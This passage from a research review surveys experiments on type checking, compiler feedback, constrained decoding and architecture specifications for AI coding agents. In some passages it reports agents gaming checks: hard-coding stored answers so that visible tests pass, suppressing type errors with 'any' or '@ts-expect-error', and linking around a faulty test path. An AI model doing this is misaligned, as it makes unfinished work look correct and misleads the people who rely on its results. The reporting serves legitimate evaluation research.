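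The other remedy is a complete checker, meaning one that permits every valid program. No complete incremental checker exists for TypeScript, so the team used TOML, a simple format for configuration files, and checked only syntax. On 100 tasks, the complete checker raised the share of exactly correct files from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma-2-2B, a relative gain of 54%. For Qwen-2.5-32B, the relative gain was 2.5%. Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B, a more recent model, scored 62.5% with or without the checker because it made almost no syntax errors.

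The team then made the checker slightly incomplete by forbidding the optional space before an equals sign. The 80-billion-parameter model fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly because it ran out of time. Forbidding comments or dotted keys did no harm. It is hard to predict from a list of missing features which one will matter, since an optional space seems minor. These results support the explanation, but they concern only the syntax of configuration files. Whether a complete type checker would help a strong model write TypeScript remains untested.

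### Distortion without a faulty checker

Even a complete checker can lead a model to write the wrong code. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model must compute the rank of a matrix using PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model gives 57% probability to `torch.matrix_rank`, which no longer exists in the installed version, 19% to its replacement, `torch.linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2% to an unrelated function, `torch.matrix_power`. If the checker only removed the invalid name, the replacement should be far more likely than the unrelated function.

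Instead, `matrix_power` comes first with 58%. The checker permits the token `matrix` because some valid names begin with it, so the model usually writes it. The checker blocks `rank` only after the text already reads `matrix_`, when the best continuation left is `power`.

In a toy example from the same paper, a model writes five random bits, and the rules permit only 00000 and strings that begin with 1. Each of the 17 permitted strings should appear with probability 1/17. Constrained decoding produces 00000 about half the time, because the first bit is 0 half the time and the checker then forces the rest to be 0.

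AdapTrack fixes this by backtracking, which means reconsidering earlier tokens when the checker blocks a large share of what the model would have written next. On 1,000 GitHub files that use TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B named the right function in 21.7% of cases without constraints, 35.6% with ordinary constraints and 49.3% with backtracking. Ordinary constraints alone helped a lot here because the checker had a list of the functions in the installed version, while the model had no information about which version that was.

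Li and colleagues also tested the TypeScript type checker with four models of about 7 billion parameters. With a single attempt per exercise, ordinary constraints beat unconstrained generation in three of eight comparisons and lost in five. Constraints with backtracking beat unconstrained generation in five, tied in one and lost in two. Some losses remain because backtracking doesn't help if the checker forbids the correct program.

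### Checking after the program is finished

An agent's usual type checker has none of these problems. It runs on complete files, so it supports the whole language, and it leaves programs that compile unchanged. But the agent needs extra rounds to fix errors, and it has to understand the error messages.

Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, measured the effect of adding only a compiler. They gave 16 open models 699 tasks in C. In one condition, each model had a single attempt. In the other, a script compiled the program and returned any error message to the model for correction, up to five attempts in total. The share of programs that compiled rose by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Llama 3.3, the largest model at 70 billion parameters, went from 92.0% to 99.9%.

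Qwen 3 4B made the 79.4-point gain, starting from only 18.0%. Its second attempts shared almost no text with its first, so it seems to have started over rather than fixed errors. No other model gained more than 33 points. Most of the improvement came early. For all but the two smallest models, at least 92% of the programs that eventually compiled did so by the third attempt.

The evidence on correctness is limited because the team checked it by hand on only three tasks, with 48 programs for each condition. With the compiler, the number of programs that were wrong or didn't run fell from 26 to 14, while partly correct programs rose from 10 to 18 and correct ones from 12 to 16. Most of the gain was therefore in partly correct programs. With so few tasks, a difference of four correct programs could easily be due to chance. The study also provides little evidence about types in particular, because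 its six error categories include syntax errors and missing functions but not type errors.

Li and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*, found a much larger effect with a stronger model and a stricter language. They asked GPT-5 to solve 56 exercises in Idris, the language with very powerful types that Seemann gave as an example, and tried several kinds of help on the exercises it failed:

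| Help given to GPT-5 | Exercises solved (of 56) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Failed tests from the exercise website, one round | 27 |
| Failed tests from the exercise website, five rounds | 27 |
| A manual of its own common errors | 30 |
| The Idris reference manual | 34 |
| Compiler errors and failed tests, up to 20 rounds | 54 |

Unlike the other rows, the last row includes compiler errors, and it also has more rounds. The extra rounds alone probably don't explain the jump, since going from one round to five added nothing when the model got only the website's feedback. Most attempts on difficult exercises also went to fixing compiler errors, and once a program compiled, it usually needed only a few more attempts.

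However, this result doesn't support choosing Idris, because in Python GPT-5 solved 45 of 50 exercises at the first attempt, and every solution ran. Its Idris programs failed because of wrong syntax, missing imports and calls to functions that the standard library doesn't have. Compiler feedback helped the model write a language it had rarely seen, and helped much more than the reference manual did.

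Ronacher's experience with TanStack Router suggested that agents can't use errors from elaborate type systems. GPT-5 did use them on small exercises, though it sometimes needed many rounds. The two exercises it never solved look more like what Ronacher described, because each fix caused new compile errors elsewhere in the program.

### What the error message contains

Some of this difference may come from the messages. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, varied the message while keeping everything else the same. Two small models planned moves in 50 text adventure games, and a program rejected plans with an illegal move. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B won 14 games when told only that a move was not allowed, 18 when also told the position of the bad move, and 36 when also given a list of the legal moves. Llama-3.1-8B won 8, 9 and 29. Whether the information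 came as prose or as labelled fields made almost no difference.

The comparison suggests an experiment with real checkers, although text games are very different from type errors. If an agent passes a `Todo` to the tracker's `finish` function, TypeScript reports that the function requires an `InProgress`, but not that `start` turns a `Todo` into one. Including that information would make the message more like the repair instructions in the custom linters of Lopopolo's team. Ray and Goyal point out that no message can help with a fault that the checker doesn't detect.

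Agents don't always act on a clear error message either. *Opera* (2026) describes an agent working on ProtonMail's web client. The TypeScript compiler reported two errors in one file. The agent fixed one, then started searching the project's constants instead of fixing the other, which the compiler kept reporting. It fixed the second error only after a monitoring program reminded it.

### Whether stronger models still benefit

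Almost all of these experiments used small or old models. The decoding studies depend on open models because the checker needs the probability of every possible next token. Mündler and colleagues note that commercial services return only the chosen token. A company could build the check into its own service, as some have done to guarantee valid JSON. GPT-5 is the only model in these controlled experiments that was ever among the strongest available. It was released in August 2025, and several newer generations have followed it.

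How much type checking helps stronger models depends on how familiar the language is. On the short HumanEval exercises in TypeScript, 16% of Gemma 2's programs failed to compile at 2 billion parameters, 7% at 9 billion and 2% at 27 billion. If that trend continues, a type checker will have almost nothing left to correct on exercises of this size. But GPT-5's results in Idris, a less familiar language, show that a strong model can still gain a great deal when the compiler has information that the model lacks.

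Large projects probably fall somewhere in between, because a model may know TypeScript well but not the types a team defined last week. None of these experiments tested a current model on a large typed codebase with and without the checker's errors, so they don't show how much those errors help in the case that matters most to professional teams.

### Switching the check off

More feedback also gives an agent more reasons to use an escape hatch, such as `any` or the comment `@ts-expect-error`, which silences TypeScript's errors on the next line. No published study appears to measure how often agents suppress a type error this way instead of fixing it.

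The nearest evidence is a count of `any` in real projects. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests by agents with 269 by people, all of which changed TypeScript types. The agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, nine times the human average of 0.24. Cursor added `any` about two and a half times as often as it removed it, while GitHub Copilot removed more than it added. Maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of the people's, though the two groups may have worked on different kinds of task.

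The ratio of nine probably overstates the difference in habits. It compares uses per pull request, not per line, and the agents also used about twice as many kinds of advanced type feature, so they may have written more typed code. Lee and colleagues did not examine whether users had asked for strict types. The data are also old. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), which uses the same collection, gives its end date as August 1, 2025. Most importantly, an agent may write `any` from the start, before a type checker has reported an error, so an added `any` does not necessarily silence one.

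Individual cases show that agents sometimes silence type errors and that this isn't always wrong. In an example from *Mid-Harness* (2026), a type error stopped a test suite from running, and the agent was not allowed to edit the test file. A model that scored possible next actions gave 9 to changing the test settings to ignore this error code, and 3 to an attempt to do the same with an invalid setting. *AgenticTyper* (2026), a system that adds types to old JavaScript projects, instructs its agents to insert `@ts-expect-error` when a proper fix would change what the program does. If the error points to a real bug, the agent marks it for a person to review.

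A simple count of escape hatches would treat this careful use the same as a cover-up. To measure the rate properly, researchers would have to record each type error an agent sees and classify the edit that removes it. That edit could be a repair, an `any`, a suppression comment, a changed setting or the deletion of the whole feature. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) counts such deletions in an experiment with project rules.

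## Experiments comparing agents in typed and untyped languages

Studies of human programmers never settled how much static typing helps. In *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability*, Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues (2013) had 33 people, most of them students, complete nine short tasks both in Java and in Groovy, a dynamically typed language close to Java. Types saved time when people had to use unfamiliar classes or fix type errors, but made no significant difference when they had to fix a program that ran but did the wrong thing. A large study of GitHub projects found a weak association between programming languages and defects. In *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019) reanalysed its data and found a significant association for only four languages, with a tiny effect. In *Rebuttal to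 Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019) replied that their original study had already warned of other possible causes, such as the kind of person who prefers static languages. In *To Type or Not to Type*, Gao, Bird and Barr (2017) added types by hand to the faulty code behind 400 fixed bugs in JavaScript projects, and TypeScript's checker caught 60 of them (15%). The study leaves out bugs that programmers catch before sharing their code, and most of the work of annotating a project.

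Differences between programmers also complicate experiments on people. In an early experiment with C, working without checks on function arguments slowed programmers by about 10%, but the variation between programmers was about five times as large, according to The Shape of Code's *Evidence for the benefits of strong typing where is it* (2014). People may also repeat their first solution from memory, so Hanenberg and colleagues disguised one 1,300-line program as a video game in one language and an email client in the other. Both problems are easier to handle with agents, because researchers can run the same model many times and each run starts without any memory of the others.

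### The price of types in a small program

In March 2026, Endoh had Claude Opus 4.6 write a simplified version of Git in 13 languages. Endoh tested Python and Ruby both with and without a type checker, which made 15 configurations. The agent first implemented four commands in an empty folder, then added four more to that code. Each phase came with a specification and a test script. Endoh ran both phases 20 times in each configuration, for a total of 600 runs.

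Ruby, Python and JavaScript were the fastest and cheapest, at $0.36 to $0.39 for the whole program. By Endoh's summary, statically typed languages were 1.4 to 2.6 times slower and more expensive. But Haskell differs from Ruby in much more than its types, so the best evidence on typing comes from pairs within one language, or nearly so:

| Configuration | Cost | Time | Model calls | Lines of code |
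|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | $0.38 | 74.6 s | 13.1 | 235 |
| Python with strict mypy | $0.57 | 125.3 s | 21.4 | 326 |
| Ruby | $0.36 | 73.1 s | 13.0 | 219 |
| Ruby with Steep | $0.84 | 186.6 s | 37.4 | 304 |
| JavaScript | $0.39 | 81.1 s | 13.2 | 248 |
| TypeScript | $0.62 | 133.0 s | 23.5 | 310 |

Strict mypy raised the cost of writing a Python program by 50% and the time by 68%. The code was 39% longer, but the number of model calls rose by 63%, so the agent probably spent much of the extra time running the checker and responding to its output. Steep, a Ruby type checker that reads signatures written in a separate notation, increased code length by no more than mypy did in percentage terms, but it nearly tripled the number of model calls.

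If types help most when an agent changes existing code, they should slow it down less in the second phase. With Steep, the agent took 3.2 times as long as with plain Ruby in the first phase and 2.0 times as long in the second. The ratio of TypeScript to JavaScript also fell, from 1.9 to 1.4, but the ratio of mypy to plain Python rose slightly, from 1.6 to 1.7. Part of the fall for TypeScript may be due to project configuration files, which the agent had to create only once. The existing program was also only about 150 lines long, so an agent could read all of it and had little need for types as documentation.

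All but three of the 600 runs passed their tests, so the benchmark could measure how much time and money types add but could hardly measure how many bugs they prevent. The extra 19 cents and 51 seconds for mypy would be worthwhile if it caught one bug that the tests missed. The programs were also very short. InfoQ's *Dynamic Languages Faster and Cheaper in 13-Language Claude Code Benchmark* reports readers' objection that very few useful prototypes are as small as 200 lines.

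### Faults in the tests

A programmer who later audited the benchmark's code found that even the pass rates were unreliable. One test looked for the agent's program one folder too high. The first agent to write in Go got around this by creating a link there to its own program. From then on, the test ran that Go program, whatever language the current agent was using.

The failed Rust runs came before the link existed. When the auditor rescored the Rust programs at the right location, they all passed, which removes two of the benchmark's three failures. Endoh had noted that all three failures were in statically typed languages with unusual concepts. In one Rust log the agent had complained, apparently correctly, that the tests were wrong, and Endoh took this for a hallucination.

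Two other tests could not detect a wrong value. One of them reported a pass whether or not its condition held. The auditor also found that many programs passed every test despite leaving out large parts of the specification.

The costs and times come from the agents' sessions, not the scores, so the wrong path doesn't explain why mypy cost more than plain Python. The thin tests are a bigger problem for that comparison. If an agent stops as soon as they pass, its recorded cost leaves out the work needed to complete the program, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether the typed programs were more complete than the untyped ones.

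### Larger programs and hidden tests

The auditor then ran larger experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the first, agents had to write a decoder for zstd, a compression format, from its published specification, without internet access or a view of the tests. At the medium effort setting, the mainstream dynamic languages scored higher and cost less, much as in Endoh's benchmark. But at the highest setting, results were mixed, with more typed than untyped languages near the top.

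The second experiment used Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. This time the agents could see one set of tests, and the auditor scored them on another. Neither typed nor untyped languages dominated. One reader of a draft had predicted dynamic languages would do better on small projects and static ones would overtake them as projects grew. Pandoc is a much larger task than zstd, and typed languages did no better on it, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

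The hidden tests were essential. Before the prompt mentioned them, several agents passed every visible test with brittle code, some of which returned stored answers for the test inputs. Once the prompt mentioned them, no agent passed every visible test on its first attempt, but scores on the hidden tests rose substantially.

A language's rank can depend on a single pitfall that has little to do with typing. Clojure, a dynamic language, did badly on zstd because its ordinary conversion to a byte fails for values from 128 to 255. At medium effort, 36 of 40 Clojure programs failed some tests, compared with 5 of 40 at the highest effort. Clojure did much better on Pandoc.

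The scores also didn't account for memory errors, which some compilers prevent. A quick check of the Pandoc programs found such errors, including reads past the end of a block of data, in every C program and all but one of the C++ programs. Rust's rules prevent them in ordinary code. The auditor expected that finding and fixing these errors would make the C and C++ versions far more expensive than the Rust one. C and C++ are also statically typed, so comparing "typed" with "untyped" languages groups together compilers that catch very different mistakes.

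The auditor fixed more than 100 errors in the set-up of these experiments, counting each language separately, and expects that others remain. The auditor has not published the code. Two tasks are enough to refute the claim that dynamic languages are always cheaper for agents, but far too few to rank languages. On a third task, a board game with ambiguous rules, agents scored about zero in every language.

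### The same problems in four languages

Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, had five models attempt 100 programming-contest problems in each of Python, Java, Rust and OCaml (a statically typed functional language), for a total of 2,000 sessions. The agents could see all the tests and had up to 40 turns and ten minutes per problem. Accuracy was similar across languages, except that Gemma 4 solved only 62% of the problems in OCaml, compared with 84% in Python.

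Costs varied more, but most of the variation came from the problems, since a hard one can take many times as many tokens as an easy one. Wu and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed-effects model for each language model, which gives every problem its own baseline:

> log *T* = *a* + *b*(language) + *u*(problem) + *r*

Here *T* is the number of output tokens in a session, *u* is the effect of the problem's difficulty and *r* is the remaining variation. The language effect *b* is zero for Python, so e raised to the power *b* is the ratio of output tokens in a given language to those in Python on the same problem. For Qwen in OCaml, *b* is about 0.525, or about 1.69 times as many tokens as in Python.

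| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.28 |

Gemma's results for Java and Rust don't differ significantly from Python. All the other differences are significant.

Longer source code explains little of this. For the three open models in the table (Gemma, Qwen and GLM), the median OCaml solution was 272 tokens long, about the same as in Java, while the median session used 6,706 tokens. In Python, the median solution was 190 tokens long and the median session used 2,548. Much of the extra token use in OCaml came from recovering from errors. Of Gemma's failed OCaml attempts, 92% didn't compile, so the model rarely got feedback on whether its algorithm was correct. On one problem, Gemma had the right algorithm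 from the start but kept cycling through the same type errors, sometimes resubmitting identical code. It broke out of the cycle after 14 failed revisions, when it identified the error.

This resembles Ronacher's complaint about agents and elaborate types, but it mostly affects weaker models. Gemma made 1,196 consecutive revisions in OCaml that left its test results unchanged, whereas GPT-5.5 made 13. The stronger models compensated for being less proficient in OCaml by working in Python first. GPT-5.5 ran Python code on 27% of the OCaml problems to try out an algorithm or check a calculation before translating it. On one OCaml problem, Sonnet explored in Python for 23 turns and then wrote a solution that immediately passed all 42 tests.

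The ratios describe a typical session and may not match a team's total bill. Wu and colleagues also divided each model's total tokens, including those from failed sessions, by the number of problems it solved. By this measure, Sonnet used the most tokens in Python, 6,099 per solved problem compared with 4,534 in Rust, because a few very long Python sessions outweighed the tokens saved in typical ones.

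### Familiarity with the language

Many of the typed languages in these experiments are also less common in models' training data. The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models, holds about 200 GB each of Python and Java after deduplication, but only 12 GB of Rust and even less OCaml. AI companies don't publish their training data, and Wu and colleagues assume that the proportions are similar. A model trained on little OCaml will make more mistakes in it, regardless of the language's type system. The compiler then reports those mistakes, and the work of repairing them makes the typed language look worse in the results.

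Endoh's results help separate the effect of typing from that of familiarity, because some of the dynamic languages are also less common. Perl, Lua and Scheme have no static types, yet they cost $0.55 to $0.60, more than Go and Java at $0.50 or Rust at $0.54. If typing were the main reason for the differences, these three should have cost about as much as Python and Ruby. Familiarity fits the results better if models have seen less Perl, Lua and Scheme than Java, which seems likely, though Endoh didn't measure it.

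Familiarity may also inflate the differences between typed and untyped versions of the same language. Models have probably seen much less Ruby with Steep signatures than plain Ruby, and Endoh suggests that this is why Steep added so much more to the cost than mypy did. In the zstd and Pandoc experiments, agents tended to score higher and cost less in more popular languages, though the correlation was weak to moderate.

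Acher and Jézéquel (2026) tested the widest range of languages. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, they had Claude Code and Codex build 34 chess engines in 17 languages, including COBOL, the typesetting language LaTeX, and Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language with eight commands. A first working engine typically took a handful of prompts and cost $2 to $30 in a mainstream language, compared with about 25 to 50 prompts and $60 to $480 in the harder categories. The model's familiarity with a language can't fully explain the difference, since LaTeX is poorly suited to searching chess positions even for a programmer who knows it well. Acher and Jézéquel list six entangled factors, including the model's mastery of the language, and do not claim that any language causes better or worse results.

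Elixir seems to contradict the familiarity explanation, because it is a less common language but had the highest completion rate of 20 languages in a Tencent study. Valim (2026) cites the study in *Why Elixir is the best language for AI*, and he has a stake in the result because he created Elixir. When Endoh tried Elixir twice on the Git task, the runs cost $0.71 and $1.20, while Ruby cost $0.38 both times. Two runs are too few to refute the Tencent result, but they suggest that a language may rank differently on different benchmarks.

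Java is a better test because it is typed and about as common as Python in The Stack v2. Its cost should be close to Python's if only familiarity matters, and close to OCaml's if only typing matters. For Gemma and Qwen, Java was much closer to Python, so familiarity probably accounts for most of the extra cost of OCaml. For GPT-5.5, Java and OCaml both cost 1.30 times as much as Python. A stronger model seems to overcome most of the handicap of an unfamiliar language but still have higher costs in all three typed languages. Type checking may not explain the remaining difference, because Java programs are also longer and Python offers shortcuts for the short puzzles that Wu and colleagues used.

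### Evidence from existing projects

Types should help most when an agent changes unfamiliar code, which experiments on new programs and contest puzzles don't test. *LoLBench* (2026) tests agents on long development tasks in large existing projects. The strongest agent completed 32.0% of the Python tasks. The best rates for Java, Go, Rust and C or C++ were between 11.1% and 14.3%, and no agent completed a TypeScript task. The tasks in each language come from different projects, however, so those in the typed languages may be harder. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that at a single company, 48.4% of the Python changes made with Claude Opus were fixes, compared with 41.7% of the TypeScript changes, but the two groups also involved different code.

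The most relevant experiment, *Type Checking in Agentic Workflows* (2026) by the team behind the Python type checker Pyrefly, had agents solve problems in the same existing projects with and without feedback from a type checker. In Meta's internal code, which is mostly well typed, the checker raised the success rate from about 80% to 84%, and the agents took fewer steps. In open-source projects with few types, it made no meaningful difference. The errors it reported distracted the agents, which tidied up neighbouring code instead of doing the task.

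Checking after every edit worked best. When the checker ran only at the end, the models never went back to fix anything. Ronacher, however, had found that frequent checks filled the context window and made agents perform worse. Sparse types might explain the disagreement, since they produce many errors unrelated to the task.

However, the two halves of the Pyrefly experiment differ in more than the amount of typing. The internal half used Claude Opus and an older checker, Pyre, while the open-source half used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.3 with Pyrefly itself. The team has not yet repeated the experiment on well-typed open-source code. The agents without a checker could still read the type annotations, so the four-point gain measures only the effect of the checker's messages and excludes any benefit of the types as documentation.

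### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies has agents maintain typed and untyped copies of the same large codebase for months, then counts the defects they missed. Creating the two copies no longer prevents such a study. *AgenticTyper* set up type checking for two JavaScript projects, totaling 81,000 lines, in about 20 minutes and for about $25, without changing what the programs do. But the agents inserted 409 suppressions while clearing 633 type errors, so the typed copy would need more work before it could be used in a fair comparison.

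Agents would then carry out the same series of requests on both copies several times, because one early design choice can affect everything after it. The tests used for scoring would have to stay hidden from the agents, given how agents behaved on Pandoc. If types are worth the extra work, the typed copy should take more work per request than the untyped one at first, and less as the code grows.

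Gao and colleagues' method could show which defects typing would have prevented. For each defect in the untyped copy, researchers would add types to the faulty lines and see whether the checker reports an error. The results would depend on the checker's settings. Gao and colleagues found that TypeScript 2.0, which introduced stricter checks for missing values, caught 60 of their 400 bugs, while version 1.8 would have caught 38. Most of the bugs that version 2.0 missed were failures to do what the specification required, which fits Endoh's view that type errors are the easy ones.

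The 15% figure also gives a rough idea of how large the experiment must be. Suppose the untyped copy ends up with *N* defects and the typed copy with 0.85*N*, and that defects occur independently. The difference is then 0.15*N*, with a standard error of about √(1.85*N*), so *N* must be about 330 for the difference to reach two standard errors. *N* would have to be larger if defects shared a cause, but could be smaller if types also prevented bugs that agents now catch late or only after release.

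## Experiments that give agents architectural decisions as text

A type checker rejects code that breaks its rules, but most architectural decisions reach an agent only as text in its prompt, which the agent can ignore. Experiments can measure whether the agent follows this text and whether the resulting program works. Sometimes the text makes the agent more likely to follow the decisions but the program less likely to work.

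### One architecture in five formats

The task tracker used as an example so far comes from the most detailed of these experiments, which Canedo published in August 2026. The system has seven components: a router that handles web requests, five services (for users, projects, tasks, comments and notifications) and an event bus, which lets services react to events sent by other services. The agents had to write code that moved tasks only forward, kept each service in its own file, handled web requests only in the router and used no outside packages. Services could not call each other directly or access each other's data. Three ADRs gave the reasons for these rules, for example that separate data stores prevent bugs caused by shared data.

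Canedo wrote this architecture in five formats with the same content:

- prose, as in an ordinary design document
- diagrams, with a numbered list of rules and the ADRs
- OpenAPI, a standard format for describing a web service's addresses, inputs and responses, combined with diagrams and rules
- C4, a notation that divides a system into nested parts
- TypeScript contracts, which declare the data and each service's functions as types, plus architecture rules in pseudo-code

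Six models built the system three times from each format, for 90 runs in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every program on architecture, completeness, code quality and compliance with the rules, without knowing which format the program was built from. The table shows the average scores out of 10, and the last row shows the gap between each model's best and worst format.

| Format | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
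|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 8.42 | 7.33 | 5.58 | 6.08 | 5.83 | 5.75 |
| Diagrams with ADRs | 8.50 | 7.17 | 6.42 | 6.92 | 6.42 | 6.00 |
| OpenAPI | 8.42 | 6.58 | 7.25 | 6.83 | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| C4 | 8.33 | 6.83 | 6.42 | 6.75 | 6.67 | 6.83 |
| TypeScript contracts | 8.42 | 7.50 | 7.08 | 6.83 | 4.50 | 6.67 |
| Spread | 0.17 | 0.92 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 2.42 | 1.08 |

Canedo concludes that structured specifications are a "capability equalizer" that helps weak models a lot and strong ones hardly at all. For Sonnet, prose also used the fewest tokens, at 433,000 per run. Diagrams with ADRs used 1,060,000 because Sonnet kept rewriting working code to match the diagrams more closely.

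Three runs per cell are too few to establish this pattern. Sonnet's three runs with diagrams scored 7.25, 8.75 and 9.50, so the averages would differ somewhat even if format had no effect. If *σ* is the standard deviation between runs with the same format, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of five such averages is about

> 2.33 × *σ* / √3

The individual scores give a *σ* of about 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.86 for Haiku, so chance alone would typically produce spreads of 1.0 and 1.2 points. Sonnet's spread of 0.17 is unusually small, and Haiku's 1.67 is not large enough to rule out chance. The tenfold difference between the two models is therefore probably partly luck. The two OpenAI models don't fit the pattern, since the spread was slightly larger for GPT-5 than for GPT-5-mini.

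### Automated checks and the judge

Canedo ran an automated check of the 25 routes, the web requests that the system must handle. Gemini 2.5 Flash covered 33% of them when it worked from prose, diagrams or OpenAPI, 67% with C4 and 100% with TypeScript contracts. This may be because an agent can copy a contract straight into its program but has to translate a diagram into code.

Canedo argues that the rise from 33% to 100% needs no statistical test because the check is deterministic, but the agent's output can still vary between runs. All of Flash's percentages are multiples of one third, as they would be if there were three runs and each covered either every route or none. In that case, the agent covered every route in all three runs with contracts and in one run with prose. The judge also gave Flash's programs about 7 out of 10 for completeness, which would be odd if nearly half of them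 had no routes, so the checker may have missed routes written in a style it didn't recognise.

The checker's and the judge's scores differed most for Gemini 2.5 Pro with TypeScript contracts. Those programs got 100% on the automated checks, but their average score from the judge was 4.50, the lowest in the experiment. In 11 of the 90 runs, the checker found no broken rules while the judge gave 5 or less for compliance. In some of these programs, one service received a reference to another at startup. It could then call the other service directly without importing its file, so the checker, which reads import lines, reported no violation.

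The scores depend partly on which model is the judge. When GPT-5 also judged 30 of the programs, its overall scores had a correlation of only 0.47 with the original judge's. For compliance with the rules, the correlation was 0.37, and GPT-5's scores were 1.27 points higher.

### Sonnet without any architectural guidance

Canedo also gave Sonnet the same features, routes and data fields but no architecture. Its average score over three runs was 5.08, compared with 8.42 for prose. None of the three programs had an event bus, and they kept their data in a shared store.

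This large drop mostly reflects what the judge was asked to score. Scores for architecture and compliance fell by 4.67 and 5.00 points, which accounts for almost three-quarters of the drop in the average, and an agent can hardly comply with rules it has never seen. The result shows that Sonnet doesn't produce this particular architecture on its own, but it doesn't show that the architecture made the software better. Completeness and code quality also fell, by 2.00 and 1.67 points, but the programs still covered every route and ran their demos, so the judge may have lowered these scores too because the architecture was missing.

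Automated compliance fell only from 100% to 96.8%, even though the programs had no event bus. The checker therefore misses much of the architecture, which also makes the perfect scores for TypeScript contracts weaker evidence of compliance.

Even so, the comparison separates the effect of a specification's format from the effect of its content. Sonnet did about equally well with every format, but it still needed the content. A more skilled agent may be better at understanding a badly written specification, but it can't work out through skill alone which of several workable architectures the team has chosen.

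### Specifications that help programs pass tests

Canedo's experiment did not independently test whether the programs behaved correctly. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *BaxBench* on 28 backends (the server side of web applications), each written in 14 frameworks. They gave three models the same specifications in plain text and in OpenAPI format. With OpenAPI, the share of programs that passed every test rose by 5.8 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7.9 for o3-mini and 9.6 for GPT-4o.

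The OpenAPI specifications were also longer, averaging about 420 tokens compared with 280. Some of the extra length is notation, but some may specify details that the tests depend on, such as the exact name of a field in a response. If so, the models gained from more precise content as well as from the format. All three models are now old, and they wrote each program from a single prompt without being able to run it. In Canedo's experiment, where agents could run and repair their code, OpenAPI gave the best average for Haiku and the worst for GPT-5.

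### Requirements that make programs fail tests

In *Constraint Decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build the backend of a blogging service from a fixed OpenAPI specification, in one of eight web frameworks. Some prompts left all other choices open. Others added structural requirements, such as a layered architecture, a particular database or an object-relational mapper (ORM), which is a library that lets code handle database records as ordinary objects. A test suite ran 291 checks on the running program, and any program that broke a structural requirement scored zero.

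With all three requirements, the share of checks passed by the eight more capable combinations of model and harness was 30 percentage points lower than with none. Across all eleven combinations, including three that did badly from the start, the average drop was 27 points. The agents also read about three times as many tokens per run.

Non-compliance explains very little of this drop, which was still 28 points without the rule that gave zero to non-compliant programs. The agents mostly built the layers and used the database they were told to use, but the programs behaved incorrectly.

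Dente and colleagues estimated the effect of each requirement by comparing tasks that were otherwise identical:

| Added requirement | Average change in checks passed |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL database | −19.3 points |
| SQLite database | −14.3 points |
| Layered architecture | −9.1 points |
| SQLAlchemy (ORM for Python) | −1.5 points |
| Sequelize (ORM for JavaScript) | −0.6 points |

Requiring a database caused the most harm, but unlike a rule about how to arrange the code, it gives the agent another system to connect to and query correctly. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, wrong queries and database errors made up almost half of the logic errors. The 30-point figure therefore overstates the harm from architectural rules, and the 9-point figure for layers is a better estimate.

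Results varied widely around that average. On a smaller set of tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 29 points lower with the layered architecture, while MiniMax-M2.5 scored slightly higher. GPT-5.2 also gained 21 points when the prompt named an ORM in addition to the layers and the database. Dente and colleagues suggest that naming the ORM made it clearer to the model how to access the data. Each comparison uses only four tasks per level, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a decision that settles an open question could plausibly make the work easier.

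### Context files in real repositories

A real context file contains much more than architectural rules. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) collected 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written context files. Four agents attempted each task under three conditions: with no context file, with the developers' file, and with a file the agent had generated. They also attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from GitHub issues in well-known projects, with and without a generated file.

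Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the generated ones lowered it by 2 points on the same tasks and by 0.5 points on SWE-bench. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files raised costs by 20% to 23%, and developers' files raised them by up to 19%. However, another study, which *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) summarises, found that the files saved Codex agents time and tokens.

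The agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment did follow the instructions in their context files. They used `uv`, a Python package manager, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. With a context file they also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. Overviews of the codebase, a popular part of these files, didn't help agents find the relevant code faster.

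It is hard to show that such files help in Python projects, since models already know the common tools. The scoring also misses an important kind of benefit. If a file gets the agent to follow a design pattern, the project's maintainers may be pleased, but the test results don't change. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to instructions that agents can't find elsewhere in the repository, such as unusual conventions.

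### Why following the rules can lower the pass rate

A simple equation shows how guidance can make code follow the architecture more closely and fail more tests. Let *c* be the share of programs that follow the rules, *p*₁ the pass rate among those programs and *p*₀ the pass rate among the others:

> pass rate = *c* × *p*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *p*₀

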